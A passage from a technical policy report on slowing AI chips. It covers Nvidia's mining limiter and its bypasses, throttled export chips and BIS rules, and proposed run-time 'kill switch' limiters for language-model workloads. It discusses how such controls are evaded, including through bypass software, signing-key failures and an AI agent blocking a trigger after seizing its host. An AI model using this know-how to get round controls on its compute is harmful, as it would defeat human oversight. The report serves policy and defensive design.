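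Nvidia could fix only the cards it had not yet sold. On 29 April it released a new driver, and RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May did not work with older drivers. Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown one or two "eFuses", tiny switches on the chip that nobody can reset, so that the card would reject older firmware. The new cards had the same name and appearance as the old ones, so buyers could not tell them apart.

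The second version of the limiter worked as intended for about three months. In August 2021, the mining company NiceHash offered software that reached 70 per cent of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). TechRadar reported that a rival program, NBMiner, could also reach 70 per cent, though the recommended setting was 68 per cent. NBMiner did not remove the limiter but reduced its effect on speed.

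A group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and threatened to publish it unless the company removed the limiter. Nvidia confirmed a breach of its systems on 23 February 2022, and said the intruder took employees' credentials and some proprietary information, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. Nvidia refused the demand, and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022) reports that on 1 March Lapsus$ also threatened to publish Nvidia's chip files unless the company made its drivers open source by 4 March. The group also claimed to be selling a complete bypass of the limiter's second version, according to HotHardware's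 *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*.

On 8 May 2022, NiceHash released a bypass that restored full speed on every limited card except two newer models, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. Neither TechPowerUp's report nor Lal's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3000 series LHR mining limit gets fully bypassed* (2022) links the bypass to the stolen data. Eleven days later, NiceHash reached 90 per cent of full speed on the two remaining models (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

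Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining on 15 September 2022, which made the limiter unnecessary. Nvidia removed the limit in its Windows driver of 12 October and in a new Linux driver.

### A failed lock and a modest deterrent

Del Rizzo had promised a limit that nobody could remove. By that standard all three versions failed, although they lasted for different lengths of time:

| Version | Cards | On sale from | First major failure | Full speed restored |
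|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Original RTX 3060 | 25 February 2021 | Under 3 weeks (Nvidia's own driver) | The same driver, in some machines |
| Second | Revised RTX 3060 and most other limited cards | Mid to late May 2021 | About 3 months (70% of full speed) | After almost a year |
| Third | RTX 3050, 12 GB RTX 3080 | 2022 | Under 5 months (90% of full speed) | October 2022, by Nvidia |

The table shows that the limiter was more effective than the word "bypassed" suggests. From August 2021 to May 2022, miners who used the new software on a second-version card still lost about 30 per cent of their speed. That was a long time for miners, because a card could pay for itself in months.

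Smith put the profit from an unthrottled RTX 3060 at about $5 a day in March 2021. If the card cost its list price of $329, drew 119 watts (the figure in Expreview's test) and ran on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would earn back its price in 66 days at full speed, 96 days at 70 per cent and 140 days at half speed. These estimates are rough, because miners often paid more than the list price and their income changed from week to week. Still, the limit made the card a worse investment without making it a bad one. Miners would choose unlimited cards first, but might well buy limited ones if they could find nothing else.

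Lal noted in May 2022 that older cards without the limit often resold at a premium, so at least some buyers were willing to pay more to avoid it. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, judged that the limit had made the cards somewhat less appealing to miners, even though mining programs had broken it.

It is much harder to say whether the limit achieved its purpose of getting more cards to gamers. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* puts limited cards at over 80 per cent of the company's shipments of current gaming GPUs in the three months to 1 August 2021. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took this as a sign that most of the cards had gone to gamers. But the percentage doesn't show who bought the cards, and miners could buy limited cards as easily as gamers could.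 In Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript*, the company told investors that cryptocurrency's contribution to its gaming revenue was "difficult to quantify".

Sales of the special mining cards don't show whether the limiter worked either. They came to $266 million that quarter, against the $400 million Nvidia had expected. Miners may have preferred limited gaming cards, which they could resell to gamers, or they may have bought less of everything after cryptocurrency prices fell that spring. Falling prices and Ethereum's switch to proof of stake eventually removed the demand that the limiter was meant to discourage. The limiter seems to have failed to block mining but modestly deterred it, mostly in its first year, and nobody measured its effect on supply.

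### From mining to AI

The detector is the part of this history that applies least to AI. It had to recognise only one fixed program, because a miner who changed the computation would have the result rejected by the network and earn nothing. A detector for AI training would have to recognise a large family of programs, because developers keep changing the number format, batch size or model design for ordinary reasons and can still end up with a useful model. The energy signal that Rahman and Tajdari use is harder to change, but Nvidia's experience provides no evidence of how well it would hold up when people have a financial reason to disguise it.

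Miners could also test workarounds unusually easily. Their programs displayed the hash rate, so they could see within minutes whether a change had worked, and every gain earned them money the same day. An AI developer whose chips slowed down would get similar feedback from training speed. A detector that reported to an inspector without slowing the chip would reveal less to the developer, but it would no longer limit the workload automatically.

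The reward for evasion also differs. Mining paid small sums to many people, who could all use the same bypass program. The payoff from training a model comes later and is less certain, but a single company or state might gain far more from it than any miner did. It could afford to develop its own bypass and would have strong reason to keep it secret. NiceHash announced its bypass publicly, so Nvidia knew that the limiter had been defeated.

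Partial evasion matters in both cases. A throttle that halved each chip's speed would raise the number of H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP from 32,000 to 64,000. If software restored the chips to 70 per cent of full speed, about 46,000 would be enough, still over 40 per cent more than without the throttle.

A failure like that of March 2021 could happen to any throttle that accepts signed software, because the throttle depends on the signer never releasing the wrong file or losing control of its key. The 2022 breach shows that criminals will attack a chip company partly because of a limiter, and Lapsus$ had far fewer resources than a state. Placing the limit below the software, as Ma and Forzani propose, would protect it from a faulty driver but make mistakes harder to correct. Nvidia had to leave the weakness in thousands of cards it had already sold, even though its limiter was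 partly software.

Nvidia also controlled whether the limit existed. It adopted the throttle voluntarily and dropped it when the business reason disappeared, and it has since opposed building kill switches into its chips. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) notes that the release notes for the October driver did not mention the change. The public learned of it from a Reddit user who found that his card mined twice as fast as before. A government that relied on a manufacturer's throttle would need to run its own tests after every update.

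## Chips slowed at the factory to satisfy export rules

Nvidia has sold chips to China that run slower whatever the workload, because US export rules stop it from selling faster ones there without a licence. Unlike Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to recognise mining before it could slow it, these chips need no detector or trigger. Nvidia sets the limit before the sale, and it lasts for the life of the chip.

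The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Since October 2022, American companies have typically needed a BIS licence to sell chips above certain technical thresholds to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Those thresholds have changed several times, and Nvidia redesigned its chips for China to stay below them.

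### How the rules measure a chip

The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that had an arithmetic score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. A manufacturer could therefore comply by reducing either number below its threshold.

BIS now calls the arithmetic score total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × L

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × M × L, where M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula includes the 2 because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets that give speeds in FLOP per second already include the 2, so TPP is that speed, in trillions, times L. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts.

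The A100 performs 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion, which gives 148 × 16 = 2,368. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but 296 × 8 gives the same score.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the thresholds in October 2023 and told officials to presume that they would deny licences for China. The new version dropped the link test and added performance density:

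PD = TPP / A

A is the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon made with modern transistors. It is 826 for the A100 and 814 for the H20, which gives densities of 6.0 and 2.9 respectively.

The density test stops manufacturers from dividing a fast chip into several slow ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main threshold, and a buyer could put four in one server. But each quarter would have the same density as the whole chip, 19.

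The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 below the 2,400 threshold and its density is 0.3 below the 3.2 threshold, so Nvidia evidently designed it around these thresholds.

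Nvidia's published specifications show what it cut from each chip:

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other GPUs (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2,039 | 600 | 4,992 |
| A800 | 312 | 2,039 | 400 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 900 | 15,824 |
| H800 | 989 | 3,350 | 400 | 15,824 |
| H20 | 148 | 4,000 | 900 | 2,368 |
| H200 | 989 | 4,800 | 900 | 15,824 |

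### Slower links: the A800 and H800

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800. These chips matched the A100 and H100 in AI arithmetic and memory bandwidth, but their chip-to-chip links ran at only 400 GB per second. With the PCIe connection added, the total was still below the rule's threshold of 600 GB per second.

The cut in link speed was less severe than it looks, at least for the A800. A chip with slow links has to do more arithmetic for each byte it exchanges, or it will sit idle waiting for data. An A100 needs 520 FLOP per byte exchanged to stay busy, and an A800 needs 780. The unrestricted H100 needs about 1,100, because Nvidia had increased its arithmetic speed more than its link speed. The A800 therefore had faster links relative to its arithmetic speed than the best chip American companies could buy. The H800 was more constrained, needing about 2,470 FLOP per byte.

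The best public evidence on the H800 comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran continuously. The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of those hours.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange tokens. DeepSeek reports that communication between servers would have taken about as long as the computation. Its engineers scheduled the two to overlap and limited each token to at most four servers. They also avoided splitting single layers across chips, the method that needs the fastest links. Handling communication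 still took up 20 of each chip's 132 cores.

At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged 343 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak, not far below the 40 per cent assumed earlier for an H100. The H800's figure is somewhat inflated because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

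The link limit did not prevent DeepSeek from training a strong model. It is unclear how much the limit slowed the work, because DeepSeek did not repeat the run on H100s, and the company's own figures leave out its earlier research and failed experiments. The limit mattered so little partly because it applied to the links inside a server, while traffic between servers went over a separate network. DeepSeek puts the usable speed at 160 GB per second inside a server and 50 GB per second between servers. The slower network was already the tighter constraint, and the H800's reduced link speed did not affect it.

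BIS had closed this route long before DeepSeek published these results in December 2024. It dropped the link-speed test, which left the A800 and H800 over the limit on arithmetic. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had described such a change as simpler than looking for a "sweet spot" between computing power and link speed. But CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* also warned that it could catch the chips used for video games. The change did catch the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version of it for China.

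### Slower arithmetic: the H20

Nvidia made the opposite compromise with the H20, cutting its arithmetic speed to 15 per cent of the H100's but keeping the full link speed and fitting faster memory. The resulting chip is poor at training but good at inference, although BIS had set out to limit general computing power and neither task appears in its formula.

On the roofline model, the H20 becomes compute-bound at 37 FLOP per byte and the H100 at nearly 300. Training and prefill are far above both thresholds, so they run about 6.7 times slower on the H20. Decode for a few users is below both, so it benefits from the H20's 19 per cent higher memory bandwidth.

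The formulas given earlier for prefill and decode make it possible to estimate the times for LLaMA 2-13B, the Meta model whose weights take up 26 GB:

| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of an 8,192-token prompt | 0.22 seconds | 1.44 seconds |
| One decode step for 8 conversations of 8,192 tokens | 23.8 milliseconds | 19.9 milliseconds |
| One decode step for 100 conversations of 512 tokens | 20.3 milliseconds | 28.0 milliseconds |

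These times assume that the chips reach their advertised speeds, and the prefill row ignores attention. The H20 is faster than the H100 with a few long conversations but slower with many short ones, because arithmetic speed then becomes the limit. It can also hold more conversations at once, since it has 96 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB. An operator who runs prefill and decode on separate servers could avoid much of the slowdown by using H20s only for decode.

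The penalty is hard to avoid in training. If H20s had reached the same fraction of their peak speed as DeepSeek's H800s, the main run would have needed about 13,700 chips to finish in the same 54 days. With 2,048 chips, it would have taken almost a year. The run would still have been possible, but finishing it in 54 days would also have required more buildings and electricity for the extra chips.

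The slowdown is smaller for reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, where generating answers takes 70 per cent of the time, a run on H20s would take 2.7 times as long as on H100s if both chips generated answers at the same speed. A developer with some faster chips could use them for the updates and lose much less time.

The US government eventually decided that the H20 was too useful to export freely. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government agreed that summer to let sales resume, but the Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

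### Meeting the letter of the rule

The H20 is one of many designs that would satisfy the limits. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025), August Ning and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University identified the features that the rules restrict and searched for better designs within the limits, using language-model inference as the test. Their optimised designs improved prefill by 4 per cent and decode by 27 per cent compared with a restricted device.

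The roofline model predicts this difference, since TPP restricts arithmetic directly but does not measure the path to memory.

Ning and Wentzlaff also asked which measurements best predict how fast a chip will run a workload. Chips with the same theoretical arithmetic speed can differ widely in real performance. When they added architectural limits to the existing measures, the spread of performance among the designs was up to 42.4 times narrower than with arithmetic speed alone. A regulator using such a combined rule could predict much more accurately how each permitted chip would perform.

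The current export rules partly depend on whether a company designs or markets a chip for data centres, which it can influence through its choice of product name and customers. Ning and Wentzlaff propose defining gaming chips by their architecture instead, so that their design would limit their AI performance. This would make the permanent limit more selective without adding a detector. The limit would still apply to every owner of the chip, and Ning and Wentzlaff's published figures are for inference, so they do not show how well such a rule would restrain training.

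### The rules in December 2026

US policy has since moved away from slowed chips and towards keeping China behind by allowing sales of older ones. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the full arithmetic speed of the H100, so its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, and its memory is faster than either chip's. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips.

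BIS made the change official in January 2026. It now decides case by case, instead of presuming denial, on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The bandwidth limit closes part of the gap that the H20 had exposed. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and buyers have to follow export compliance procedures. A 25 per cent tariff applies when the chips pass through the United States.

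Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing also hindered imports because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries that August. Each buyer's US licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

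Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is almost 19 times the 32,000 chips needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. China's import decisions may therefore affect its computing power more than any change Washington makes to a chip's speed.

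A limit on the chips sold to China also does not stop Chinese companies from renting faster ones abroad. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access supplies about 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips about 22 per cent. If these estimates are right, almost half of China's AI computing power comes from sources that slowing exported chips does not affect.

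BIS addressed renting in an interim rule filed on 16 November 2026 and in force three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that share their work.

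About 758 H100s have a combined TPP of 12 million. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with its H800s, that many chips could complete DeepSeek-V3's full training in about five months. The rule therefore allows a training run of that size, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A data centre already serving such companies above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. One that starts serving them later needs a licence at that point, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers are expected to keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers.

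The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates too, with an exception for preapproved companies.

Lawyers disagree with BIS about how new the restriction on renting is. BIS claims its 2023 rule already prohibited renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

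Unlike TPP, the remote-access rule distinguishes between uses. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. But Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the largest Chinese customers in Malaysia, also build advanced AI models. Mint reports that applicants must show that a data centre does only commercial work that poses no threat to national security. Officials will have to judge this from records and visits, because the chips run equally fast whether they are running a recommender system or training a model.

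### A limit without a detector

The main advantage of slowing a chip at the factory is that nobody has to recognise a dangerous workload. The limit cannot raise a false alarm or miss a disguised training run, and it does not collect data about the owner's work. An official can check compliance before the sale by comparing a few measurements with the thresholds. A faulty driver once removed the mining limiter, but it could not restore circuits that the manufacturer had permanently disabled. The limit also does not depend on a trigger that an AI agent could block after taking over the host computer.

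Slowing a chip at the factory slows it for every user. A Chinese hospital training a model on H20s would work at the same reduced speed as a military laboratory. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) criticises export controls for this lack of precision, which arises because officials do not know who holds a chip after export or what it is used for, so they restrict all chips above a certain performance. The H20 slows some phases of computation more than others, but this does not separate harmless uses from harmful ones. It also leaves decode fast, and an agent needs decode to carry out a long attack.

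The limit also cannot be adjusted when policy changes. When BIS tightened its rules in 2023, the A800s and H800s already in China kept running, and DeepSeek used some of them for its best-known model. Owners of H20s could not have them sped up when the US government approved H200 exports to China, and would have had to buy new chips.

Better algorithms erode the limit, as they do a compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, an H20 could do after 21 months what once required an H100. Competitors with faster chips benefit from the same progress, so the H20's owner remains behind them. The limit therefore keeps some of its value for a government that wants to preserve a lead, but it is much less useful for keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach. CNAS concludes that controls with that second aim have to cover more and more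 chips over time.

When BIS tightened the rules in 2023, it sought an alternative by asking for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with dangerous abilities. It suggested that it might exempt chips with such hardware from the controls. CNAS favours this approach, along with location checks and limits on how many chips can work together. A manufacturer could then sell a fast chip and restrict only some of its uses, but it would again need a reliable way to identify those uses.

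## A design for slowing language models at run time

A chip that runs at full speed until told to slow down needs circuits that can impose the limit during a computation. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani, working with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff at Princeton University, published designs for four such circuits. Each restricts one part of a GPU's memory system, and the strictest of its several settings leaves one eighth of the normal resource. Three mainly slow prefill, and the fourth mainly slows decode. A separate detector or an official has to determine when to switch them on.

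### How the limiters work

The way limiter shrinks the L2 cache, which the simulated chip divides into 40 banks. Within each bank, a piece of data's address determines its row, and each row has 16 slots, called ways. When a row is full, new data overwrite old data. For each setting, the limiter stores a list of the ways that may accept new data. At the strictest setting, only two of the 16 ways may accept new data, so a 40 MB cache soon works like a 5 MB one. Data already in the closed ways stay readable, so the design doesn't need a circuit to clear them.

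The delay limiter delays each request on its way from a core to the L2 cache. A counter measures the delay in clock cycles (about 0.7 nanoseconds each on an A100) and then releases the request. At the strictest setting, the L2 cache's response time is eight times as long as normal.

The response limiter sits at the cache's exit. A counter issues one credit every few cycles, and a bank can send a reply only when it has a credit. Until then, the reply waits in a small buffer. At the strictest setting, each bank sends at most one reply every eight cycles.

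The shared-memory limiter works inside each core, where the shared memory has 32 banks. Each bank can normally serve one access per cycle, but the limiter puts the banks into groups and lets each group serve only one. Groups of two cut the maximum number of simultaneous accesses from 32 to 16, and groups of eight cut it to four. Malek (2026) identified this limit in an undergraduate thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, by cutting one memory resource after another in a simulator. Malek also wrote and tested the circuit in RTL, the kind of code engineers use to produce chips.

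Engineers already use similar circuits to restrict individual programs, usually so that they can share a machine fairly. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology reserves cache ways for high-priority programs, and the way limiter is based on the same idea. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one chip's cores, cache and memory among several customers, although the division is coarse and does not change while a program runs. MemGuard, a research system, gives each processor core a budget for memory traffic. The gaming chips that Ning and Wentzlaff proposed would also run one kind of application slowly, but the restriction would be permanent. Ma and Forzani's design is unusual because it uses these tools to restrict a program that the operators no longer trust.

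### What the circuits would cost

Ma and Forzani estimate the cost in flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each. The way limiter needs one bit for every way, at every setting, in every bank:

flip-flops = ways × settings × banks = 16 × 8 × 40 = 5,120

They describe this as the cost per setting, but the formula has already multiplied by the eight settings, so 5,120 is the total.

The delay limiter needs a counter and a place to keep the waiting request in each bank. Counting to 1,600 cycles takes 11 bits, and a request is 256 bits long:

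flip-flops = (counter bits + request bits) × banks = (11 + 256) × 40 = 10,680

The response limiter counts only to eight, which takes 3 bits. It also needs 1 bit for the credit and 256 for the waiting reply:

flip-flops = (counter bits + credit bit + reply bits) × banks = (3 + 1 + 256) × 40 = 10,400

The shared-memory limiter needs no flip-flops, because it only adds logic that chooses among requests the core already stores. All four limiters together would store about 26,000 bits, while the L2 cache alone stores over 300 million. The circuits are clearly small, although these counts leave out wiring, other logic and the work of checking the design.

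The estimate for the delay limiter may still be much too low, because it includes storage for only one request per bank. If a bank could delay only one request at a time, later requests would queue behind it, and the limiter would cut bandwidth as well as adding delay. Prefill would then slow sharply, but in the simulation it hardly slowed. Delaying many requests at once requires a longer buffer. To accept a new request every cycle during a 1,600-cycle delay, the 40 banks would need room for about 16 million bits, or 5 per cent of the L2 cache's capacity. That is about 1,500 times the published figure, though a manufacturer could probably accommodate it.

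### Speed lost at the strictest setting

Ma and Forzani tested the limiters in Accel-Sim, a cycle-by-cycle GPU simulator that they configured to resemble an A100. They ran NVIDIA's heavily optimised code for matrix multiplication and attention. Most of the detailed results come from two matrix multiplications. The first represents prefill and processes 4,096 tokens together. The second represents decode and processes 128 tokens, as if generating the next token in each of 128 conversations.

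| Limiter | Strictest setting | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways | 2 of 16 ways accept new data | 80% | 3% |
| Delay | L2 latency eight times normal | 3% | 80% |
| Responses | One eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory | 4 simultaneous accesses instead of 32 | 63% | 17% |

A loss of 80 per cent means the work takes five times as long. The response and shared-memory limiters make prefill take almost three times as long and decode about 1.2 times as long.

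The way and delay limiters have nearly opposite effects because prefill reuses the data in the L2 cache and decode mostly does not. Delaying each access slows decode because the cores have little other work to do while they wait. In prefill, a core can usually switch from waiting threads to ones that are ready.

The team considered six other limits but designed no circuits for them. Slowing the clock of the network that connects the cores to the L2 cache cut prefill performance the most, by 87 per cent, but it also cut decode performance by 59 per cent and would slow almost anything else on the chip. Slowing the main memory's clock cut prefill performance by 60 per cent and decode performance by 68 per cent. Closing whole rows of the L2 cache cut prefill performance by 71 per cent and decode performance by only 1 per cent. However, the effect was erratic because closing rows changes where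 the chip puts each piece of data, and at some settings too much data landed in the same few rows. Closing ways avoids this problem because it does not change how addresses map to rows.

In the simulation, cutting main-memory bandwidth to an eighth reduced decode speed by only 51 per cent, much less than the roofline formula predicts. By that formula, a multiplication with 128 tokens and the matrix size that Ma and Forzani used performs about 123 FLOP per byte. This is below the A100's threshold of 153, so memory bandwidth should determine its speed, and the cut should reduce that speed by 87.5 per cent. The simulated program probably spent much of its time waiting for individual memory accesses and did not use all the available bandwidth.

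The delay limiter works best on programs that are waiting in that way. Attention during decode really was limited by memory bandwidth in the simulation, and the delay limiter slowed it far less than it slowed the matrix multiplications. A decode program that kept more requests in progress at once might therefore lose less than 80 per cent of its speed.

### From two multiplications to a whole model

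To estimate the effect on complete models, Ma and Forzani added up the simulated times of the main operations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. For prefill they used one prompt of 4,096 tokens. For decode they used 128 conversations of varying length, averaging about 2,000 tokens. Each limiter affected the matrix multiplications similarly in all three models, and these operations took up most of the time, so the totals followed the pattern in the table.

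These totals are estimates, because no complete model ran in the simulator. They leave out the small operations between the large ones. For the longest multiplications, the team simulated the first two billion instructions and scaled up the result, a method it found accurate to within 5 per cent. NVIDIA's code did not include DeepSeek-V3's form of attention, so the team used the roofline model to estimate how long that attention would take.

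The balance changes when conversations are long, because attention then takes up more of each decode step. In the earlier example of LLaMA 2-13B with eight conversations of 8,192 tokens, one decode step takes 39 milliseconds on an A100 at its advertised speed, with 26 spent reading the conversations' caches and 13 reading the weights. If the delay limiter made reading the weights five times slower but did not affect reading the caches, the step would take 90 milliseconds, so decode would be 2.3 times slower instead of five. Newer models store less data per token than LLaMA 2-13B, but agents often have much longer conversations.

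The choice of limiter matters even more for a request that has both phases. With the same model and conversations, reading an 8,192-token prompt (prefill) takes about 0.7 seconds and writing a 1,000-token answer takes 39 seconds. Closing most of the L2 ways would make prefill five times slower but lengthen the whole request by only about 10 per cent, while the delay limiter would make the whole request take about 2.3 times as long. The way limiter would be more useful against a workload that reads far more than it writes, such as a model sorting through stolen documents.

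Batch size also affects how well each limiter works. Ma and Forzani varied the number of tokens in one multiplication from 128 to 4,096. The delay limiter had the most effect on small batches and the others on large ones, and the two effects crossed between 512 and 1,024 tokens. A server that decodes for a thousand users at once, or mixes prefill and decode in the same batch, may therefore fall between the two cases in the table. An authority would have to know something about the batch size or switch on several limiters together.

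Two limiters together usually slow a program less than their separate effects would suggest, because once one part of the chip is the bottleneck, restricting another adds little. If the effects were independent, two limiters that each halve the speed would together cut it to a quarter. A few pairs slowed the program more than expected. Closing L2 ways while also slowing main memory did this in prefill, since the smaller cache sends more requests to the slower memory. Reducing main memory's clock and the width of its data path together had a similar effect in decode. All of these pairs include a limit on main memory, and none of the four circuits the team designed provides one.

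The paper measures such interactions with a score:

score = log((P_ab × P_base) / (P_a × P_b))

P_base is the normal speed, P_a and P_b are the speeds under each limit alone, and P_ab is the speed under both. If each limit alone leaves 50 per cent of the speed and both together leave 25 per cent, the score is log 1, or zero. If both together leave 20 per cent, the score is log 0.8, which is negative. Ma and Forzani nevertheless describe positive scores as a sign that two limits reinforce each other, which would be correct if they had calculated the scores from running times instead of speeds. Their explanations of the individual pairs make sense either way, but the formula is not a reliable guide to the sign of the scores.

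### How quickly a limit takes effect

Each limiter can change its setting in one clock cycle, but the program takes longer to settle at its new speed. Ma and Forzani measured this by applying a limit midway through a prefill computation and counting the instructions the chip completed in every 1,000 cycles.

With the shared-memory limiter at its strictest setting, prefill settled within about 5,000 cycles, or 3.5 microseconds at the A100's 1,410 MHz. Milder settings took 2,000 to 3,000 cycles, and the response limiter took 5,000 to 7,000. The way limiter was the least steady, with large swings in speed, and took about 80,000 cycles to settle, because data in the closed ways remain useful until the program moves on to other data.

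Ma and Forzani say that 80,000 cycles take about 50 milliseconds, but at 1,410 million cycles per second they take about 57 microseconds, almost a thousand times less. The mistake makes their design look slower to take effect than it is. An A100 needs about 0.7 seconds to read an 8,192-token prompt with LLaMA 2-13B, so even the way limiter would reach its full effect within the first 0.01% of that time.

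They could not measure a settling time for the delay limiter in the same way. In decode, the chip kept issuing instructions at a similar rate after the cut, and the lost time appeared as a long wait at the end for a few remaining instructions. The total running time still increased as expected.

Checking the signed message that triggers the slowdown would add little to these times. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) puts this check at about 1,376 cycles, or one microsecond on an A100. A detector or human official would almost certainly take longer to notice a problem than the chip would take to slow down.

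### How far to trust the simulator

Accel-Sim can badly misestimate the running time of individual programs. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) compares it with a real RTX A6000, a workstation GPU from the same generation as the A100, on 143 programs. The simulated running time was wrong by more than 80 per cent for about one program in ten, and the largest error was 543 per cent.

The L2 cache, where three of the four limiters are, seems to be especially hard to simulate. In *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026), a baseline simulator had an average error of 37 per cent over 53 programs, and a more realistic model of the L2 cache brought the largest improvement. The improved simulator still had an average error of 28 per cent on the A800, which has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the A100.

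The results still have some value despite these errors, because Ma and Forzani compare the same program with and without a limit, so some of the simulator's error affects both runs and cancels out. The main pattern also follows from how the two phases use memory, and measurements on a real A100 confirmed that prefill and decode multiplications put different loads on the chip. It is reasonable to expect a smaller L2 cache to slow prefill much more than decode, but much less certain that the loss would be 80 per cent rather than 60 or 90.

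The evidence for newer chips is weaker. Since the H100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a unit that moves blocks of data to the cores without using ordinary instructions. Ma and Forzani expect their limiters to keep working because these blocks still pass through the L2 cache, but the older version of Accel-Sim cannot model the unit. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026) reports that when this version was set up to resemble an H100, its running times for matrix multiplication were wrong by 46 per cent. Testing the limiters on a newer chip would need a better simulator or a physical prototype, and Ma and Forzani did not test them in any physical chip.

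### Which other programs slow down

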